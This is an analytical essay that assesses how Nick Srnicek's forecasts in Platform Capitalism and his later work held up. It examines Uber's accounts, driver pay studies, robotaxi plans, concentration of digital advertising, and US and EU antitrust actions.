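# Nick Srnicek's forecasts about platforms and AI, and how they held up

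## The theory behind the forecasts and how to score them

Nick Srnicek is a political economist who studies digital companies and has taught at King's College London since 2017 (King's College London profile, *Nick Srnicek*). He is best known for a short book on platforms. He uses that word for firms that provide the digital infrastructure on which different groups of users interact, and that collect data from those users. In the book, he forecast which kinds of platform would last and which would fail. He has since revised those forecasts and extended them to artificial intelligence (AI).

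Srnicek (2017), in *Platform Capitalism*, treats technology companies as businesses that have to make profits to hold off competitors. He sets aside their founders' values and their political ambitions. He argues that the need for profit narrows what a company can plausibly do next, which makes some forecasting possible. *The Parameters of Platform Capitalism*, a review of the book, calls this an "unapologetically economistic reading" but does not fault him for it. The approach limits a forecaster, though, because it gives only a small role to courts, legislatures and unions, which can decide a company's fate.

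### Why money flowed to platforms

Srnicek builds on the economic historian Robert Brenner's account of what Brenner called the "long downturn", the decades of low profitability since 1973. American factories led the world after 1945, but by the mid-1960s Japanese and German competitors were undercutting them, and South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and eventually China joined in later. The world could now make more goods than it could sell at the old profit, which put pressure on prices. *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?* (Morozov, 2026) explains that many weaker firms stayed in the market because they had sunk too much capital in their plants to withdraw.

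After the financial crisis of 2008, governments soon turned against borrowing and spending, which left interest rates as the main tool for reviving the economy. The US Federal Reserve cut its target rate from 5.25 per cent in August 2007 to between zero and 0.25 per cent by December 2008. Central banks around the world also created money to buy bonds and other assets, and had bought more than $12.3 trillion worth by the beginning of 2016. Both policies lowered the return on safe investments. Investors who wanted higher returns had to take more risk, for instance by backing technology companies that had never made a profit.

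American companies also had spare money, holding $1.9 trillion in cash and similar assets in January 2016. Srnicek notes that technology companies dominated this hoarding, partly because they can move intellectual property to a tax haven far more easily than a carmaker can move a factory. He uses the term "surplus capital" for all this money whose owners were looking for a return, and he thinks it paid for the boom in start-ups.

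Brenner's history is contested. Morozov mentions a 2003 essay in which the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi disputed it. But most of Srnicek's forecasts don't depend on Brenner being right. The argument about investors requires only that interest rates were low and cash was plentiful after 2008, which was true whatever had gone wrong in manufacturing. The long downturn matters mainly to the broader claim that platforms would not restore growth to the economy.

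In an April 2023 interview with Morvan, Srnicek repeated the argument about cheap money from *Platform Capitalism*. By then the Federal Reserve had raised rates to fight inflation, a change he called "potentially momentous". The higher rates also made it possible to test his argument, which nobody could have done in 2016. If cheap money was keeping the unprofitable platforms going, higher rates should have hurt them badly while the profitable ones survived.

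### How a platform grows and protects itself

A traditional manufacturer learned almost nothing about how customers used its product after they bought it, but a platform keeps learning about its users because they deal with one another on its software. Srnicek compares data to oil, a raw material that a company has to extract and refine before it is worth much.

One of Srnicek's better examples is Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour a jet engine runs and maintains the engine itself. It uses sensor data from every flight to schedule repairs and design the next engine. Srnicek cites estimates that margins on maintenance are about seven times as high as those on engine sales. An outside repair firm without the flight data will find it hard to win the maintenance work.

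Platforms need users before they can collect much data, and two mechanisms attract those users. The first is network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join Facebook because their friends are there, and each new member gives others more reason to join. Google's search results improve as more people search. Uber has to attract both drivers and riders, and each group makes the service more useful to the other. This kind of growth is cheap because a platform that needs more capacity can rent servers and doesn't have to build a factory.

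The other mechanism is cross-subsidisation, which means selling one service below cost, or giving it away, and covering the loss with other income. Google gives away email and earns its money from advertising. It also let phone makers use its Android operating system for free, and by 2016 Android had more than 80 per cent of the smartphone market. By all accounts Srnicek had seen, Amazon lost money on every delivery under its Prime subscription.

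Services that are free or sold below cost still have to be paid for. Advertisers supplied 89.0 per cent of Google's revenue and 96.6 per cent of Facebook's in the first quarter of 2016, so a slump in advertising would have put the free services at risk too. A start-up that sells everything below cost has no profitable business to draw on, so its investors have to cover the loss, which connects the argument about surplus capital to the argument about platforms.

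Once a platform is large, its size protects it. A rich competitor can copy the software, but it cannot easily buy the users or the years of data. Srnicek therefore doubted that investment alone could topple a monopoly like Google, though he allowed that the leaders' positions "are not unassailable". He expected large platforms to collect ever more kinds of data, take over systems that other businesses must go through, such as a phone's operating system, move into one another's markets, and make it hard for users to leave.

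Srnicek's theory is hard to test because it includes two opposing trends. Competition should increase as Google, Facebook and Amazon enter one another's markets, but network effects should reduce it. Srnicek recognised this in *The challenges of platform capitalism*, a short article for the British think tank IPPR, where he described monopolisation as a counter-trend that balances the growing rivalry. Almost any outcome would fit the theory unless the forecast specifies which market it is about.

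### Five types of platform, later three

The book sorts platforms by how they make money.

| Type | How it makes money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Sells targeted advertising, using data about its users | Google |
| Cloud | Rents out computing hardware and software | Amazon Web Services |
| Industrial | Supplies the systems that connect factory machines to the internet | Siemens |
| Product | Owns goods and rents them out as a service | Zipcar, a car-hire club with its own fleet |
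| Lean | Takes a cut of each transaction and leaves workers, vehicles, property and upkeep to others | Airbnb |

Companies do not always fit in one row. Amazon spans nearly all of them. Apple mostly falls outside the scheme, because 68 per cent of its revenue came from selling iPhones and Srnicek regards it as an electronics maker. A company can also change type: Uber would become a product platform if it owned a fleet of self-driving cars. Anyone who checks a forecast about lean platforms therefore has to look at what each company owned at the time.

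By October 2019 Srnicek had cut the five types to three. In an interview with DigiLabour (2019), a Brazilian publication, he kept advertising and lean platforms and merged industrial platforms into the cloud type. He left out product platforms without explanation, although he had named them in the book as one of the forms that platforms would move towards.

He saw different prospects for the three that remained. Advertising platforms were reaching the limits of their market, with Facebook and Google already dominant in English-language digital advertising. Lean platforms were struggling. Uber's share price had fallen sharply since its stock market listing, and other highly valued start-ups had become wary of the same scrutiny. Cloud platforms were gaining size and power. Amazon had in effect become a cloud company, Microsoft had revived itself by moving into cloud computing, and Google was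 putting more and more effort into it.

The same companies had begun to offer "artificial intelligence as a service", which lets other businesses rent machine learning instead of building it. Srnicek told DigiLabour that very few firms could do this globally. He named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, said there might be a few others, and thought the tendency towards monopoly was becoming even stronger among them.

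He had also begun to look beyond the United States. Recent trade agreements included clauses on the free flow of data, which in practice meant data flowing to America. Companies were offering poorer countries cheap or free technology in return for data, and his clearest example was a Chinese AI firm that supplied facial recognition to Zimbabwe. He saw no hope of such countries catching up with the platforms' owners. Tax havens helped the companies keep the profits, and he considered the international talks then under way on digital taxation very weak. The rest of the interview covered remedies, such as city-owned ride-hailing services and regional public clouds, and his next book, on housework and care.

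Much of this described 2019. Uber's share price and Microsoft's recovery were public facts, so Srnicek showed no foresight in reporting them. Only the direction he predicted for each type of platform can be scored. His turn to cloud was not wholly new, since the book had already said that, for profitability, "Amazon is more the future than Google, Facebook, or Uber". His emphasis on AI services was the larger change.

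### Where the forecasts appear

Srnicek made the forecasts in five main places:

- **End of 2016:** *Platform Capitalism*, which carries a 2017 copyright date. It forecast trouble for lean platforms and growing power for the large ones.
- **October 2019:** the interview with DigiLabour.
- **June 2020:** an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Srnicek (2020), in *Data, Compute, Labour*, argued that data was not the main cause of monopoly in AI.
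- **April 2023:** the interview with Morvan, in which he expected the owners of computing hardware to set the terms for AI.
- **October 2025:** the book *Silicon Empires*. According to the description in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), AI "looks set to consolidate" the power of the largest technology companies.

A revision from 2020 or 2023 cannot count in favor of the 2016 book. If data turned out to matter less than hardware, that supports the later work and counts against the book.

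### How to score them

Srnicek called the forecasts in the book "broad-brush predictions" and used wording such as "seem likely" instead of probabilities, so the usual scoring formulas cannot be applied. A common one, the Brier score, takes the probability a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 95 per cent chance scores about 0.90, while someone who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. Srnicek's forecasts have to be judged in words instead, and the judgement should answer four questions about each one.

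The conditions Srnicek attaches to a forecast count as part of it. The future he sketches at the end of the book, for example, depends on the tendencies he has described continuing.

Srnicek gave few dates by which his forecasts should have come true. He expected many on-demand services to close within "the next couple of years", a period that ended around the end of 2018. "The coming years" is vaguer, but it can plausibly mean about ten years at most, and ten years have now passed since the book came out.

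Srnicek's remark that advertising platforms were reaching their market limits could mean that Google and Facebook would grow more slowly, or only that they had little market share left to win. The first reading can be tested against a forecast cited in the book, that digital advertising would grow by 9.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2019, down from 14.7 per cent in the five years before. If the two companies' advertising sales grew much faster than 9.5 per cent a year after 2019, the first reading was wrong.

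**Did the stated cause produce the result?** Srnicek explains his forecasts, and people who use his theory rely on those explanations more than on any one result.

Srnicek calls his forecasts "tendencies", and he writes that political efforts "can stall or reverse" the tendency for the internet to break up into closed platforms. This reservation is fair, so a forecast remains undecided if the trend stopped after a regulator stepped in, but it was wrong if the trend stopped without political intervention.

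A forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Suppose an analyst predicts in 2016 that a scooter-hire company will close within three years because its investors will run out of cheap money. The company closes in 2018 because the city has banned scooters from its streets, though its investors are still offering money. With the same reasoning, the analyst would probably misjudge the next scooter company, in a city with no ban.

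## Why Srnicek expected Uber and similar firms to fail, and what happened

Srnicek made his forecast about lean platforms three times in *Platform Capitalism*, with some differences. In the second chapter he wrote that these models "seem likely to fall apart in the coming years". In the third he expected "a large number of these services to go out of business" within "the next couple of years", and others to become luxury services for people willing to pay high prices for convenience. A few pages later he wrote that, if current tendencies continued, lean platforms would "either go bankrupt or shift into product platforms". His example of the shift was Uber's plan for driverless cars.

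He thought some platforms would probably survive, such as those for data entry and other small online tasks, because they could draw on very low-paid workers in poorer countries. He also wrote that "Uber, rather uniquely, has the sweet spot", but this referred only to how often people use the service, since demand for journeys never stops. In the same pages he called Uber "perhaps the worst offender" among firms that took losses to grow, and he expected protests by drivers to raise its costs. A profitable Uber without its own fleet would therefore count against the forecast.

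### Uber's accounts

Uber lost money on its operations every year until 2023. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income also includes tax, interest and changes in the value of Uber's stakes in other companies, and these have often been larger than the operating result. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Uber's annual results.

| Year | Operating result | Net result | Main reason for the gap |
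|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −3.0 | +1.0 | Gains from leaving Russia and South-East Asia |
| 2019 | −8.6 | −8.5 | Little gap |
| 2020 | −4.9 | −6.8 | Investments lost value |
| 2021 | −3.8 | −0.5 | Investments gained value |
| 2022 | −1.8 | −9.1 | Investments lost value |
| 2023 | +1.1 | +1.9 | Investments gained value |
| 2024 | +2.8 | +9.9 | Tax benefit |
| 2025 | +5.6 | about +10 | $5.0 billion tax benefit |

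The tax benefits come from Uber's earlier losses. A company can use past losses to reduce future tax, but it may count that saving as an asset only once it expects enough profit to use it. When Uber reached that point, it recorded years of future savings at once. Reuters' *Uber Q3 revenue beats* (2025) put net income for the third quarter of 2025 at $6.6 billion, including $4.9 billion from these tax benefits. A year later, net income was $512 million after a $476 million loss on investments, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of Uber's regulatory filing. Operating income rose 30 per cent over the same year, to $1.4 billion.

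That rise in operating income depends on a $479 million legal charge that Uber took in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Without the charge, operating income in that quarter would have been about $1.6 billion, more than in the 2026 quarter. But the 2026 quarter also had costs of its own. Uber's adjusted operating income, which excludes certain items, rose 38 per cent to $2.3 billion, so the underlying business probably did improve.

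The profit is small next to the money that passes through the app. Gross bookings are the total that customers pay for rides and deliveries, including the part that goes to drivers and restaurants but not tips. In the fourth quarter of 2025 Uber earned $1.8 billion of operating income on $54.1 billion of gross bookings:

1.8 ÷ 54.1 = 0.033, or about 3.3 per cent.

The same calculation gives about 2.6 per cent for the third quarter of 2024, using figures from Fortune (2024), and about 2.3 per cent for the third quarter of 2026. On a $20 ride, that is between 45 and 70 cents. Srnicek was right that this is a low-margin business, but wrong to think that one of this size could not cover its costs.

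### When investors' money became expensive

Srnicek described lean platforms such as Uber as "entirely reliant on a vast mania of surplus capital", and in 2016 he had good evidence for this. Uber, Airbnb and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi had taken 59 per cent of all funding for on-demand start-ups in 2015, and Uber was reportedly losing $1 billion a year in China alone. Funding for American start-ups had also dropped sharply at the end of 2015, which he took as a sign that investors' enthusiasm was already over.

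Uber raised a further $8.1 billion when it listed on the stock market in May 2019, and credit stayed cheap for almost three more years. The real test of Srnicek's forecast began in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising its target rate from near zero. By July 2023 the rate had reached 5.25 to 5.5 per cent. Uber made its first quarterly operating profit, $326 million, in the second quarter of 2023, when interest rates were near their peak.

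Higher rates did change how Uber behaved. In May 2022 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told employees that investors' mood had shifted and that the company would now aim for free cash flow and treat hiring as a privilege. Srnicek had considered a similar response, writing that low-margin services without new funding could either close or "cut costs and increase prices". He thought many would close, but Uber took the second option.

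The test has a weakness, because by 2022 Uber was listed on the stock market, had several billion dollars in cash and no longer needed venture capital. Private companies had less protection. Investors valued Convoy, an American company that matched lorry drivers with freight, at $3.8 billion in April 2022, but it closed in October 2023. Its chief executive blamed both a freight recession and the contraction in capital markets, so even this case supports Srnicek only in part. Uber did depend on venture capital, but only temporarily. By August 2026 it had produced about $10.1 billion of free cash flow in twelve months, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026), and was offering €13 billion for the German delivery group Delivery Hero.

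### Lost economies of scale and rare purchases

Srnicek also argued that outsourcing makes a service inefficient. A taxi company can buy its cabs in bulk, while each Uber driver buys a car individually. An Airbnb host hires a cleaner for one flat, while a hotel employs a team. He expected these higher costs to make lean platforms more expensive and less productive than their traditional competitors.

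This argument is weak because Uber does not pay for its drivers' cars. A driver who pays too much for a vehicle earns less, but this affects Uber only if enough drivers leave. In Srnicek's scheme, leaving such costs to workers is part of what makes a platform lean. His argument depends on workers no longer accepting these costs, but he did not show that this would happen.

Uber also tried something close to the alternative. From 2015 its subsidiary Xchange Leasing bought cars and leased them to drivers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that it was losing about $9,000 per car, and Uber got rid of the business. Srnicek also left out one way in which Uber is more efficient than taxis. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared Uber drivers with taxi drivers in up to five American cities. The share of working time spent with a passenger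 in the car was about 30 per cent higher on average for Uber drivers. Krueger had earlier done paid work for Uber, but the result is plausible, because an app can find a nearby passenger faster than a driver cruising the streets can.

His point about infrequent purchases holds up better, though perhaps for a different reason. Uber's customers took 4.1 billion trips, counting deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026, and 215 million people used it in an average month, which is about six trips per person per month. People book home cleaning less often, and cleaning platforms did badly. But people book an Airbnb even less often, and Airbnb is far more profitable than Uber for its size because each booking is large.

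Whether the customer and the worker can do without the platform seems to matter more. Srnicek noted that independent cleaners can often earn more than a platform can afford to pay them, and a household that likes its cleaner can arrange the next visit privately. But calling last week's driver wouldn't help someone who needs a ride within five minutes.

### Worker rights

Srnicek's most specific claim about labour was that pushback would probably leave "an economically unsustainable business, once basic worker rights are given to employees". He used estimates that companies saved around 30 per cent of labour costs by treating workers as independent contractors. He also cited a class action in which the drivers' side calculated that Uber would owe them $852 million if they were employees, while Uber calculated $429 million. Uber settled the case for $20 million in 2019, and the drivers remained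 contractors.

The UK is a better test. In February 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Uber drivers who brought the case were "workers", a legal status between employee and self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not to protection from unfair dismissal. Uber soon extended holiday pay, a pension and a wage floor to all its British drivers, more than 70,000 people, and set aside $600 million for past claims. It stayed in the country and made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

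So the forecast was wrong about basic rights as British law defines them. But Uber limited the ruling's effect by guaranteeing the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepts a trip. The judges had held that working time includes the time a driver spends logged in and ready to work, waiting for a trip. Waiting takes up a large part of a driver's day, so this saved Uber a lot of money.

New York City closed much of that gap. Since February 2019 its minimum pay formula has accounted for the time drivers spend without a passenger. Uber stayed there too, although it has at times stopped drivers from logging in when demand was low. California is less useful as evidence, because voters passed a 2020 ballot measure that kept drivers self-employed before anyone could see whether the business would survive a change. Uber and other companies spent more than $200 million on the measure. The effect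 of full employment status across Uber's main markets remains untested. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, and it is too early to see what that costs.

### Where the profit came from

Uber first stopped some of its largest losses by leaving the markets that caused them. It sold its Chinese business to Didi in August 2016, a few months before Srnicek's book came out, and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018. In both cases it took a stake in the buyer. The "massive struggle between two unprofitable firms" that Srnicek used as an example ended in a deal, and both firms later became profitable.

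Uber also raised its prices. Rakuten Intelligence, a market research company, estimated that the average American ride with Uber or Lyft cost 40 per cent more in spring 2021 than a year earlier. A shortage of drivers during the pandemic explains part of the increase, but it also fits Srnicek's view that the early fares were too low to last. His idea that the survivors would become luxury services does not fit Uber, which has 215 million customers a month.

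Food delivery made Uber less dependent on rides. Szumski (2026) found in *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research company Morningstar, that delivery bookings had grown 22 per cent in a year and were within $1 billion of ride bookings. Each service brings customers to the other. Advertising is a much smaller business, running at about $1.5 billion a year in early 2025, but it costs little to provide. Srnicek had described an early form of this advertising at the grocery delivery company Instacart, where food suppliers and retailers took on delivery costs in return for advertising space. That arrangement was not enough to make Instacart profitable at the time.

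The remaining source is the drivers. For years Uber took a fairly predictable share of each fare. It then began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using an algorithm. Two studies looked at what followed:

- **United Kingdom:** Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their own records from Uber. After the new pricing arrived in 2023, Uber's median share of a fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Average hourly pay fell from more than £22 to about £19, after inflation but before the drivers' own costs.
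- **United States:** Len Sherman of Columbia Business School (2025) examined tens of thousands of trips and estimated that Uber's share rose from about 32 per cent in 2022 to 42 per cent by the end of 2024.

Neither study used a random sample. The British drivers volunteered through a campaign for drivers' rights, and comparing pay before and after 2023 cannot fully separate the effect of the new algorithm from that of other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same trips. Uber disputed the British findings. But the British study followed the same kind of records over several years, and both studies found a change in the same direction, so Uber probably increased its profit in part by keeping a larger share of fares.

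Uber's published accounts do not show what share of a typical fare it keeps. Revenue was 24.7 per cent of gross bookings in the third quarter of 2026, but that ratio includes deliveries, and Uber counts the whole fare as revenue in some countries and only its own share in others.

Srnicek had anticipated part of this. He wrote that these firms' profitability seemed to come from removing costs and lowering wages, "and not by anything substantial", and he took that as a sign of weakness. But profit from lower driver pay is worth as much to shareholders as profit from better technology, provided the drivers keep driving.

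### Hubert Horan's case against Uber

Hubert Horan, a transport consultant with long airline experience, made the most detailed argument that Uber could not work. In *Will the Growth of Uber Increase Economic Welfare?* (2017) and a long series of articles for the website Naked Capitalism, he went through the costs of a taxi ride one by one. Drivers, vehicles and fuel make up most of the cost, and Uber could not provide any of them more cheaply than an existing taxi company. Growth would not help much either, because every additional ride needs more of a driver's time, whereas Amazon could spread the cost of its software and warehouses over more sales. Uber could therefore become profitable only by gaining enough market power to charge passengers more or pay drivers less.

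Horan's best-known figure, that passengers were paying only 41 per cent of the cost of their trips, was weaker than this reasoning. In the year to September 2015 Uber had revenue of $1.4 billion and a loss of $2 billion, so its costs were $3.4 billion, and 1.4 ÷ 3.4 gives 41 per cent. But that revenue was mostly Uber's own share of the fares, and the calculation left the drivers' share out of both revenue and costs. If Uber kept a fifth of each fare, passengers paid about $7 billion towards total costs of about $9 billion, or 78 per cent. The gap was still large, but Uber could close it by raising fares moderately and cutting spending.

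In August 2023, after Uber's first operating profit, Horan wrote that the company was not "really profitable yet" but was getting closer. He attributed the improvement to higher fares and a smaller share for drivers, not to greater efficiency. He also set out an antitrust case against the company. Uber's later accounts show that it did become profitable, so his doubts have not held up. His explanation of how Uber would have to become profitable has held up much better, and it is more precise than Srnicek's because he specified that the money would come from riders and drivers.

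### What happened to the other companies

Srnicek discussed several other lean platforms, including the cleaning company Homejoy. Homejoy had already closed in July 2015, so its failure was part of his evidence and cannot count as a successful forecast.

| Company | What happened | Did the forecast hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Listed in 2020; $2.6 billion net income in 2024 | No |
| Lyft | Listed in 2019; first annual net profit, $23 million, in 2024 | No, though it struggled for years |
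| Instacart | Listed in 2023; agreed in October 2026 to a sale to DoorDash | No |
| TaskRabbit | Bought in 2017 by the company that runs most Ikea stores | Partly: it survived, but not independently |
| Didi | Won the Chinese market in 2016; annual profit in 2023 | No |

Instacart may be the most striking of these. Srnicek gave grocery shopping as an example of a service that people buy too rarely, and wrote that Instacart was losing money on 60 per cent of its business. DoorDash, an American delivery company, agreed to pay about $17 billion for Instacart. Investors had valued it at $39 billion in March 2021, so those who bought in at that price lost more than half their money. Srnicek's view that surplus capital had pushed prices too high was reasonable, but the company was still worth a great deal after prices fell.

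Chinese regulators, rather than problems with capital or margins, caused Didi's worst period. They ordered its app out of the country's app stores in July 2021, days after it listed in New York, and later fined it about 8 billion yuan.

The table favours survivors because the book, written in 2016, discussed the best-known companies. Many smaller services disappeared within roughly the two years Srnicek gave. Luxe, which sent valets to park customers' cars, stopped its service in 2017. Handy, a cleaning platform that had competed with Homejoy, sold itself to a larger home-services company in 2018. This part of the forecast was probably right, but it was fairly safe, because most start-ups fail or sell themselves cheaply and Srnicek didn't specify how many failures would count as "a large number".

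### Uber and self-driving cars

Srnicek forecast that lean platforms could survive only by owning what they rented out. Uber was working towards this in 2016 by developing self-driving cars, but later gave up. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. It also gave up its electric bicycles and scooters that year. As a result, Uber owned fewer vehicles than before when it made a profit in 2023.

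Uber has since returned to self-driving cars, mainly by finding passengers for them. Singh (2026) reported in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* that Amazon's subsidiary Zoox put its vehicles on Uber for the first time in November 2026, joining more than 30 other partners. Each partner builds the car and the driving software, while Uber handles the booking and payment. In this model Uber is still a lean platform, but companies supply the cars instead of individual drivers.

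However, Uber has also begun to pay for vehicles. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that Uber planned to spend about $10 billion over the next few years to deploy 120,000 self-driving vehicles, and described the company's investment in fleets as a change from its earlier approach. If all of that money went on vehicles, Uber would spend about $83,000 on each, enough to cover much of its price. Uber would then bear a cost that it has mostly left to others, apart from experiments such as Xchange Leasing.

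Uber has few self-driving vehicles so far. According to Szumski, it expected to have 700 on its platform by the end of 2026, some of them belonging to partners. Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* put the next year's target at more than 2,000, which is less than 2 per cent of 120,000. In London, the British company Wayve had permission to run 15 cars for Uber, each with a safety driver. Ten years after the book, Uber had not gone bankrupt or become a product platform.

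Uber may yet become one. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has increasingly entered new American cities without Uber, and Szumski thinks this makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance vehicles and keep them on its own balance sheet. Srnicek described this outcome, but he expected lean platforms to change because their investors' money would run out. Uber would instead be buying cars with its own profits, because a competitor had the technology and did not need Uber to find passengers.

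## Whether platform markets became more concentrated

Srnicek expected the profitable platforms to do much better than Uber. In the third chapter of *Platform Capitalism*, he explained how their data, cash and huge numbers of users would give them power over whole markets.

Srnicek expected network effects and data to turn early leads into "permanent positions of industry leadership". He saw Google's investment in Nest, a maker of home heating controls, and Amazon's Echo speaker as ways to gather more data, since both put sensors in people's homes. Platforms also compete to control the points that users pass through on the way to other services. For instance, if shoppers start their searches on Amazon, Google loses searches it could have sold ads on.

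These pressures push companies from different industries into the same markets, which Srnicek called the "convergence thesis". Once there, each company tries to lock in its users and keep their data from rivals, a practice he called enclosure. His strictest example was Facebook's Free Basics programme, active in 37 countries, which gave people free access to Facebook's services and let other services join only through Facebook.

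Srnicek expected intense competition among the giants as well as monopoly, so a fight between Google and Amazon would not count against him. Other developments would have:

- The largest companies' combined share falls although no regulator has intervened.
- A newcomer takes a large share without an established platform behind it.
- The giants specialise and stay out of one another's markets, a possibility that Srnicek himself raised.
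- They open their systems to rivals without a legal order.

### Who gets the advertising money

Advertising is the best market for a test because the book gives starting figures. In 2016 Facebook, Google and Alibaba were on course to take half of the world's digital advertising. Emarketer's *Meta to Surpass Google in Digital Ad Revenues for First Time Ever* (2026) forecast 26.8 per cent for Facebook's owner, Meta, and 26.4 per cent for Google, which together is more than all three companies had in 2016. Amazon's 9.0 per cent brings the total to about 62 per cent. Marketing Dive, using the same forecast, put TikTok's owner, ByteDance, at 7.9 per cent, which brings the four companies' share to about 70 per cent.

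The American figures are harder to compare. Srnicek put Facebook and Google's combined share of online advertising revenue at 76 per cent, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2017) put it at 77 per cent for 2016. A year and a half later, Fortune (2018) reported only 58 per cent. Most of that drop probably comes from different counting methods. The analyst measured gross spending, which includes money that Google passes on to the websites showing its adverts, while Emarketer, the source of the later figure, usually deducts it.

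Consistent figures start in 2020. Google and Meta's combined share of American digital advertising fell by about six percentage points between 2020 and 2025, according to Emarketer's *The Triopoly’s market share dip exposes new digital trends*. With Amazon included, the share fell by only two points, from 73.9 to 71.9 per cent, so Amazon must have gained about four. The ten largest companies' combined share rose from 80.8 per cent in 2024 to 84.1 per cent in 2025, according to an industry survey reported by The Keyword. Much of what Google and Meta lost therefore seems to have gone to other big companies.

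The three companies' share of all American advertising, including television and newspapers, rose over the same period. PPC Land reported that digital advertising grew from 63.7 to 81.8 per cent of the total, which explains the difference:

2020: 73.9% of digital × 63.7% = 47.1% of all advertising

2025: 71.9% of digital × 81.8% = 58.8% of all advertising

The pattern is similar abroad. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) cited an estimate that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon took 57.6 per cent of all advertising revenue outside China, up from 43.8 per cent five years earlier. The research company WARC put the 2026 figure at 59.7 per cent and expected 61.5 per cent in 2028, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). With China included, the five largest sellers, which MediaNews4U (2026)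 listed as Google, Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba, had 58 per cent of the world total.

This is strong evidence for concentration but weaker evidence for monopoly. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives large companies more weight. Emarketer's four world shares give:

26.8² + 26.4² + 9.0² + 7.9² ≈ 1,560

American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Digital advertising as a whole falls somewhat short of that, and the many smaller sellers would add little to the index. Narrower markets, such as search, are far above the threshold.

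Srnicek also remarked in 2019 that advertising platforms were reaching their limits. Google and Facebook reported selling $204.5 billion of advertising in 2019 and $490.9 billion in 2025, which is growth of almost 16 per cent a year, far above the 9.5 per cent benchmark. He was wrong if he meant that their sales would slow, but right if he meant that they had little American market share left to win.

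### Amazon and TikTok

In 2018 Emarketer did not expect Amazon to take much from Google and Facebook in the short term. By 2025 Amazon was selling $68.6 billion of advertising. It knows what people buy as well as what they look at, an advantage few newcomers could copy. Amazon's rise shows that Google and Facebook could not keep the market to themselves, but it closely fits the convergence thesis, because the challenger was a giant from a neighbouring market.

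TikTok is harder to reconcile with Srnicek's forecast. ByteDance launched it outside China in 2017, and Emarketer forecasts that it will take 4.8 per cent of world digital advertising in 2026, over half as much as Amazon. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* projected that its advertising revenue would reach $45.2 billion by 2027. Srnicek had doubted that money alone could overcome a leader's advantage in users and data. TikTok got around its lack of users by choosing videos according to what each viewer watches. A new user doesn't need friends there, so the network effect that protected Facebook mattered much less.

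But unlike a typical newcomer, ByteDance already had Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and plenty of money to spend on finding users abroad. It also did not displace Meta, which copied TikTok's format in a feature called Reels. Emarketer expects Meta's advertising revenue to grow by 24.1 per cent in 2026 and credits Reels with part of the gain. Srnicek was probably wrong about how well network effects keep challengers out, but right that the leaders would survive.

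### Courts and regulators

Three American cases and one European law bear on whether these positions are permanent.

| Case or law | Main decision | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, US | August 2024: a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly | September 2025: he banned exclusive deals and ordered some data sharing, but let Google keep its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
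| Google advertising technology, US | April 2025: a judge found illegal monopolies in two kinds of software for selling adverts on websites | November 2025: closing arguments on remedies, with the government asking for the sale of Google's advertising exchange |
| Meta, US | November 2025: a judge ruled that the government had not proved a current monopoly | January 2026: the Federal Trade Commission appealed |
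| Digital Markets Act, EU | Since March 2024, special rules have applied to the largest platforms | April 2025: fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. January 2026: the European Commission began specifying how Google must share search data |

The search case partly supports Srnicek. Google handled about 89 per cent of American searches in 2020, and the judge accepted that data from so many searches helped it improve its results. But Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to Apple and other companies that made it the default search engine. If data had protected Google completely, it would hardly have needed to pay so much. Srnicek's account of gatekeeping covers this behaviour, although he wrote about companies that own the gateway, and Google was largely paying other companies for access to theirs.

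The Meta ruling counts against the idea that a leading platform's advantage is permanent. The judge noted that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from strangers, an area where Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. He was deciding whether the company had a monopoly in 2025, so the ruling does not show that Meta lacked one when it bought Instagram in 2012.

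None of these decisions had broken up a company by the end of 2025, and the two against Google came after most of the growth in concentration. Regulation therefore can't explain the trend in market shares, so Srnicek's forecast can be judged by that trend. In the United States, politics has arguably restrained TikTok, the challenger, more than the leaders. A 2024 law led ByteDance to hand control of the app's American data and algorithm to a joint venture in January 2026.

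The European law is a better test of enclosure. It calls the companies it covers "gatekeepers", the word Srnicek used in 2016. Apple now allows other app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Meta lets users of other messaging services contact people on WhatsApp. Both companies made these changes because the law required them to, which supports Srnicek's view that they would otherwise keep their systems closed.

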